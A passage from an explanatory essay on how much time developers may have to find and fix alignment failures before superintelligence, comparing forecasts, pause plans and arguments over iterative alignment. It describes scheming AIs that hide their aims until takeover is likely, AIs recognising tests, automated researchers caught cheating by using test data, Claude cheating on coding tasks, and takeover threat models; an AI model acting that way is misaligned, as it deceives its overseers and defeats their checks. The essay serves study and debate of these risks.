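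4. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. The AIs then start an intelligence explosion.

Most of the alignment work happens during the pause. At first nobody has to trust the AIs, because they run in guarded data centres where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and people check anything suspicious. Researchers use the AIs' work to make them more trustworthy, until the AIs will do honest alignment research, which can then total tens of billions of researcher-years. In the best case, this research produces a more mathematical kind of AI that replaces today's neural networks and is proven to be aligned. People also debate which values the AIs should have.

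Alexander says the plan is to spend about ten years on alignment, but his dates put the handover only about five years after the pause. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* also refers to "a cautious decade spent solving alignment", which fits the dates better if it includes the earlier stages. Even five years is 30 times as long as the two months expected in the scenario if there is no treaty.

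*Plan A by AI 2040* bases this length on how long an agreement could last, not on an estimate of how long alignment takes. Alexander points out that arms-control treaties tend to break down, and that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and might reach an intelligence explosion with them after more than a decade. Better technology would also make dangerous training runs cheaper and easier to hide. The date could still change, because *Plan A by AI 2040* says the pace should depend on what people learn about how hard alignment is. After the handover, Alexander would let the AIs wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they needed that long to be sure it was safe. He says the scenario has them start in 2040 only to keep the story moving.

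Some people would rather immediately stop making AI more capable, an approach the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The group thinks Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and more capable AIs would add little to safety research. It prefers Plan A if the agreement is fragile and those AIs would help. The choice therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is without help from more capable AIs.

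Plan A assumes that the treaty gives people years to work with AIs at roughly human level, that guards and monitoring can contain these AIs, and that the work done in those years is enough. If finding a reliable alignment method takes two months, both the slowdown ending and Plan A leave enough time. If it takes two years, only Plan A does. If it takes 20 years, neither does unless people extend the pause.

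### A company with a short lead

The AI Futures Project also published a rough alignment plan for a responsible company with no treaty and a lead of 1 to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides it into four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI speeds up research labour about threefold. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is right, Anthropic has already passed this point.
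2. **Mitigation** means getting as much safety research as possible out of AIs that might be scheming, while preventing them from doing serious harm.
3. **A pause** begins when the AIs are capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research, which is close to the start of the gap. The company spends most of its lead here.
4. **The handoff** puts the AIs in charge of building their successors, with some of the lead still left for them to work carefully.

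A company with an eight-month lead might pause for six months and leave two months for the AIs. If it paused earlier, it would have less help from AI, and pausing later would probably gain little because people would still need time to understand the AIs' research before relying on it.

The roadmap's plan gives people one long opportunity to fix the system that will take over, instead of a short one at each generation. The roadmap says that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows this plan, and it expects companies to do something much less reasonable. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 gives OpenBrain only about four months more than the racing ending. A company with a longer lead would have at least as much extra time, so its worse prospects in the roadmap come mainly from a more pessimistic view of how hard alignment is. If the lead were only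 a month or two, the shortage of time would also matter.

### When progress is gradual

Slower progress could also give people more time, even without a treaty. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes gradual scenarios in which automated research does not lead to rapid growth in capabilities. Progress levels off, and companies turn to narrower systems for particular uses. Alignment researchers would then have no fixed deadline, because superintelligence would not be on its way.

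*The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, describes a period in which AI greatly speeds up both safety and capabilities research but has not automated enough of it to cause an intelligence explosion. AI succeeds mostly in human-like ways that people can at least loosely follow, so developers could study and correct several generations before any outgrew human understanding. The scenario assumes that AI would stay this understandable, which is an assumption about how hard alignment is. Understandable AI would help even if progress were fast.

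Bowman expects this period to begin gradually but warns that it may end abruptly. The extra time comes before AI takes over research completely, so the gap between that point and superintelligence could still be as short as in AI 2027. Developers would enter that gap with more experience finding and correcting misalignment, but only in systems they could still roughly understand.

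## How many of those generations leave time to find and fix alignment failures?

If an alignment iteration (one cycle of training, testing and correction) takes at least two months, a one-year gap allows at most six. It may allow none, because a successor may replace the system before developers finish the first. Researchers also disagree about whether lessons from AIs that are too weak to take over would apply to the first AI that could.

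### An example with five generations

Suppose the first generation after full automation lasts four months and each later one lasts 0.7 times as long as the one before. Five generations then take about 11 months. If one iteration of finding and fixing alignment failures takes two months, developers have time for two iterations on the first generation and one on the second. The third generation lasts 1.96 months, which is about a day too short for an iteration, and the last two are much too short.

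A longer gap would leave much more time for each generation. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If the same five generations were spread over ten years, even the shortest would last more than ten months.

AI could also speed up the iterations. Suppose an iteration takes two months at first. AIs do one month of the work, and that part gets faster at the same rate as the generations get shorter. People spend the other month reading the results and deciding what to change, and that part stays the same length. The table compares this case with one in which iterations never get faster and one in which all the work speeds up. All the lengths in the table are assumptions.

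| Generation | Length in the 11-month gap | Iterations, if each takes 2 months | Iterations, if half the work speeds up | Iterations, if all the work speeds up | Two-month iterations in a ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.96 months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
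| Total | 11 months | 3 | 5 | 10 | 58 |

If model generations keep getting shorter, each round of finding and fixing alignment failures has to shorten at least as fast, or at some point it will no longer fit within a generation. Any step that needs a fixed amount of human time will therefore eventually become the bottleneck.

### How long an iteration takes

AI can already correct some known alignment failures within two days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents one failure at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several tests, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

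For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had no chance to refine their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures.

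These results cover only part of an iteration, because people had already identified the failures and chosen tests that could score them. Nobody knows how long it would take to notice an unfamiliar failure and work out its cause. In AI 2027, staff have two months with Agent-4 and never find out why it is misaligned. The agents in these experiments also needed monitoring, which caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using data from the tests.

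### What the forecasts leave room for

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the main forecasts, with two-month and six-month iterations. An iteration counts only if it ends before the next system replaces the one being tested. For the two AI 2027 endings, the count uses the systems in the story. For the pause in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040, the count assumes five years without a more capable system. For the other forecasts, the lower figure in a range assumes a new system every three months, and the higher figure assumes one every year.

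| Forecast | Time before superintelligence | Two-month iterations | Six-month iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, racing ending | 4 months from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 1 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's median | 5.5 months from the SAR | 2 | 0 |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | 8 months from the SAR | 3 | 0 |
| Aschenbrenner, and Davidson after full automation | Up to 1 year | Up to 4–6 | Up to 0–2 |
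| Lifland's own median, early 2026 | 2 years from the automated coder | 8–12 | 0–4 |
| Metaculus median | 33 months from "weak" AGI | 11–16 | 0–5 |
| AI 2040, during the pause | About 5 years | 30 | 10 |
| Surveyed researchers' 40% chance of a gap over 30 years | 30 years or more | At least 120–180 | At least 0–60 |

If a company replaces its system every three months, a six-month iteration of finding and fixing failures can never finish before the next system arrives, even in a takeoff that lasts 30 years. But over 30 years, each system would differ only slightly from the one before, so a lesson that arrived two systems late might still apply, though it might not in a fast takeoff. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks, so a lesson that took two months to learn would come from a system about 20 months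 of progress behind the newest.

### The first attempt that counts

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that even many iterations would leave the most important test undone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into a period Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and a period After, when it could do both. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, when nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

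The online supplement to the book, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, compares testing an AI before it can take over to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it can take over, but they would then be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works and how its successors' minds will differ.

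Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who started the discussion, replied that there will be many Bobs. One will do an intern's work, a later one will manage a team, and others might run a town and then a country. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until people made them dictators of the world. He expects misaligned AIs to cause visible harm that grows from one generation to the next, so developers would apply what they learned from many problems to a slightly harder one. He does not assume they will succeed, but if they fail, he expects them to have "had many shots and missed them all".

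Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, is more confident. He told Transformer (*No, alignment isn't solved*) that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress is smooth and no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also expects to improve safeguards a little with each model, but says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman.

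Smooth progress doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its chance of a successful takeover rose steadily from zero by one percentage point a day. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines an AI that behaves well until it believes its chance has reached 23%, then makes its attempt. If the company tricked it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would act on day 18. The company would get to study a real attempt, at an 18% risk of losing control for good.

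Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees with Barak that developers can probably study scheming AIs, meaning AIs that hide their real aims, before any could take over. But he describes a case in which schemers become able to avoid detection before they become able to take over, so developers can catch and study only the less capable ones. Near the limit of detection, developers can't tell whether a fix has removed the scheming or made the AI slightly better at hiding it. An intelligence explosion would also leave them little time to investigate.

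A co-author of the scheming research that Barak cites also expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against the misbehaviour they see, and that "it will seem like progress". Daniel Kokotajlo made the same objection to Barak's hope that each generation would be better aligned than the last. He argued that developers will see *apparent* alignment improve, while failures their tests can't detect may be getting worse.

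More generations can also add risk. Once AIs are able to take over, each new generation is another chance for alignment to fail, and one failure is enough for a takeover. If each generation has a 95% chance of being aligned, independent of the others, the chance that all of them are aligned is 77% for five generations and 36% for twenty.

### Can each system align the next?

People may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposes that they align an AI slightly beyond their own level, which aligns a slightly more capable one, and so on. People might start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take an expert a year. They would ask it to build an AI they can trust with two-year tasks, which is possible only if building that AI would take an expert no more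 than a year. Several one-year AIs could grade the new AI's work together, or give it problems they already have the answers to. After five doublings, people would have an AI they can trust with 32-year tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and would be too dangerous to trust until someone had solved alignment. Clymer thinks thousands of AI researchers that can be trusted with year-long tasks would be enough. A commenter on his post objects that this assumes the hardest part, which is making the AIs trustworthy. Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour, and it is easier to check whether an AI has tampered with a test than whether its alignment research is sound.

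Even an honest AI researcher could lead people to wrong conclusions. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a similar chain, in which people and Agent N estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be scheming. They expect errors to go unnoticed even without sabotage, because training rewards research that looks right to human judges, which leaves the mistakes people are least likely to catch.

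Combining the evidence is hard too, because automated researchers with the same training may share blind spots. Suppose each of ten tests has a 10% chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all fail together because the AI recognises that it is being tested, the chance is 10%. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but here an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment research can't rely on iteration to correct errors of judgement.

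The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because he thinks people can check some of the work well. He separates empirical research, where an experiment can show that an idea is wrong, from conceptual research, where people can only reason about whether an argument holds. AIs could start with empirical research, such as studying how a model's behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. The results would help people judge how far to trust AIs with conceptual questions. He thinks people might even get useful empirical work out of scheming AIs if the checks were strict enough, though he calls this scary and would want it to be temporary.

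His plan also needs enough time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay suggests that AI research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can measure its success in revenue and try again after a failure. If so, iterations in the five-generation example would speed up less than the generations do.

An AI might find it easier than people do to align a successor. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked why Agent-4 succeeds at this in AI 2027 when people fail. Lifland answered mainly that Agent-4 puts in perhaps 1,000 times as much high-quality thinking as people could. Its task may also be easier, since it might only need to pass on goals that training has already produced once. An AI that changed itself gradually could check at each stage that its goals had survived, but Filan pointed out that developers usually train a larger network from scratch.

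None of these advantages depends on the AI having good goals. If Agent-4 can reliably pass on its goals, people benefit only if those goals are the intended ones, so aligning the first AI in a chain becomes more important. But whether alignment lasts through a long series of updates is still an open question. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, developers have to recheck a system's guarantees whenever it changes the process that selects its successors.

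Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that companies "are not on track to align a SAR" and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They expect a SAR in 2027. A company that needs two months per iteration can complete about three more iterations before then if the SAR arrives in the middle of the year, and about six if it arrives at the end. Paul Christiano sees even less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

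### What each side has to assume

| | If earlier iterations are a poor guide | If small steps can work |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | However smoothly ability grows, AIs face a new situation once takeover is a real option | Each AI has to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself |
| Visibility of failures | Misaligned AIs hide until they can win, or tests miss the failures that matter most | Misaligned AIs give themselves away earlier, and developers fix the cause as well as the behaviour they saw |
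| Trustworthiness | An AI good enough to solve alignment is already too dangerous to rely on | The first automated researchers follow instructions, or people can check their work well enough to use it anyway |

Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong argument about the final test, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over and see what it does. But this doesn't show that the lessons from earlier systems will fail. Barak's argument is strongest for failures that AIs don't try to hide, and it gets weaker as AIs learn to recognise tests.

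Even if the pessimists are right, a long gap helps when the extra time comes before any AI can take over. Suppose the third of the five generations is the first that could take over. In the 11-month gap, developers have less than seven months and three iterations before it arrives. In the ten-year gap, they have about six years and 36 iterations. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get something right on the first try when they understand it well enough, and six years of studying weaker systems could produce much of that understanding. Carlsmith adds that research in this period could uncover evidence of danger and persuade people to stop. A long enough delay might also give people time to develop other ways of doing the research, such as computer emulations of human brains.

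If the first SAR can already take over, developers have no safe iterations left, whether superintelligence is four months or ten years away. If that SAR is misaligned, a longer gap also gives it more time to influence its successors. Extra iterations don't help much either if developers keep training against a test that misses the real problem, because they may only teach the AI to pass the test.

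Soares gives another reason for doubt in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Researchers have to understand an AI better to control its goals, and the same understanding shows others how to make it more capable. Alignment would then always lag behind capabilities, however long the gap lasted. A treaty that limits capabilities, as in AI 2040, would avoid this as long as countries complied, because researchers could use what they learned for alignment but companies couldn't use it to build a more powerful AI.
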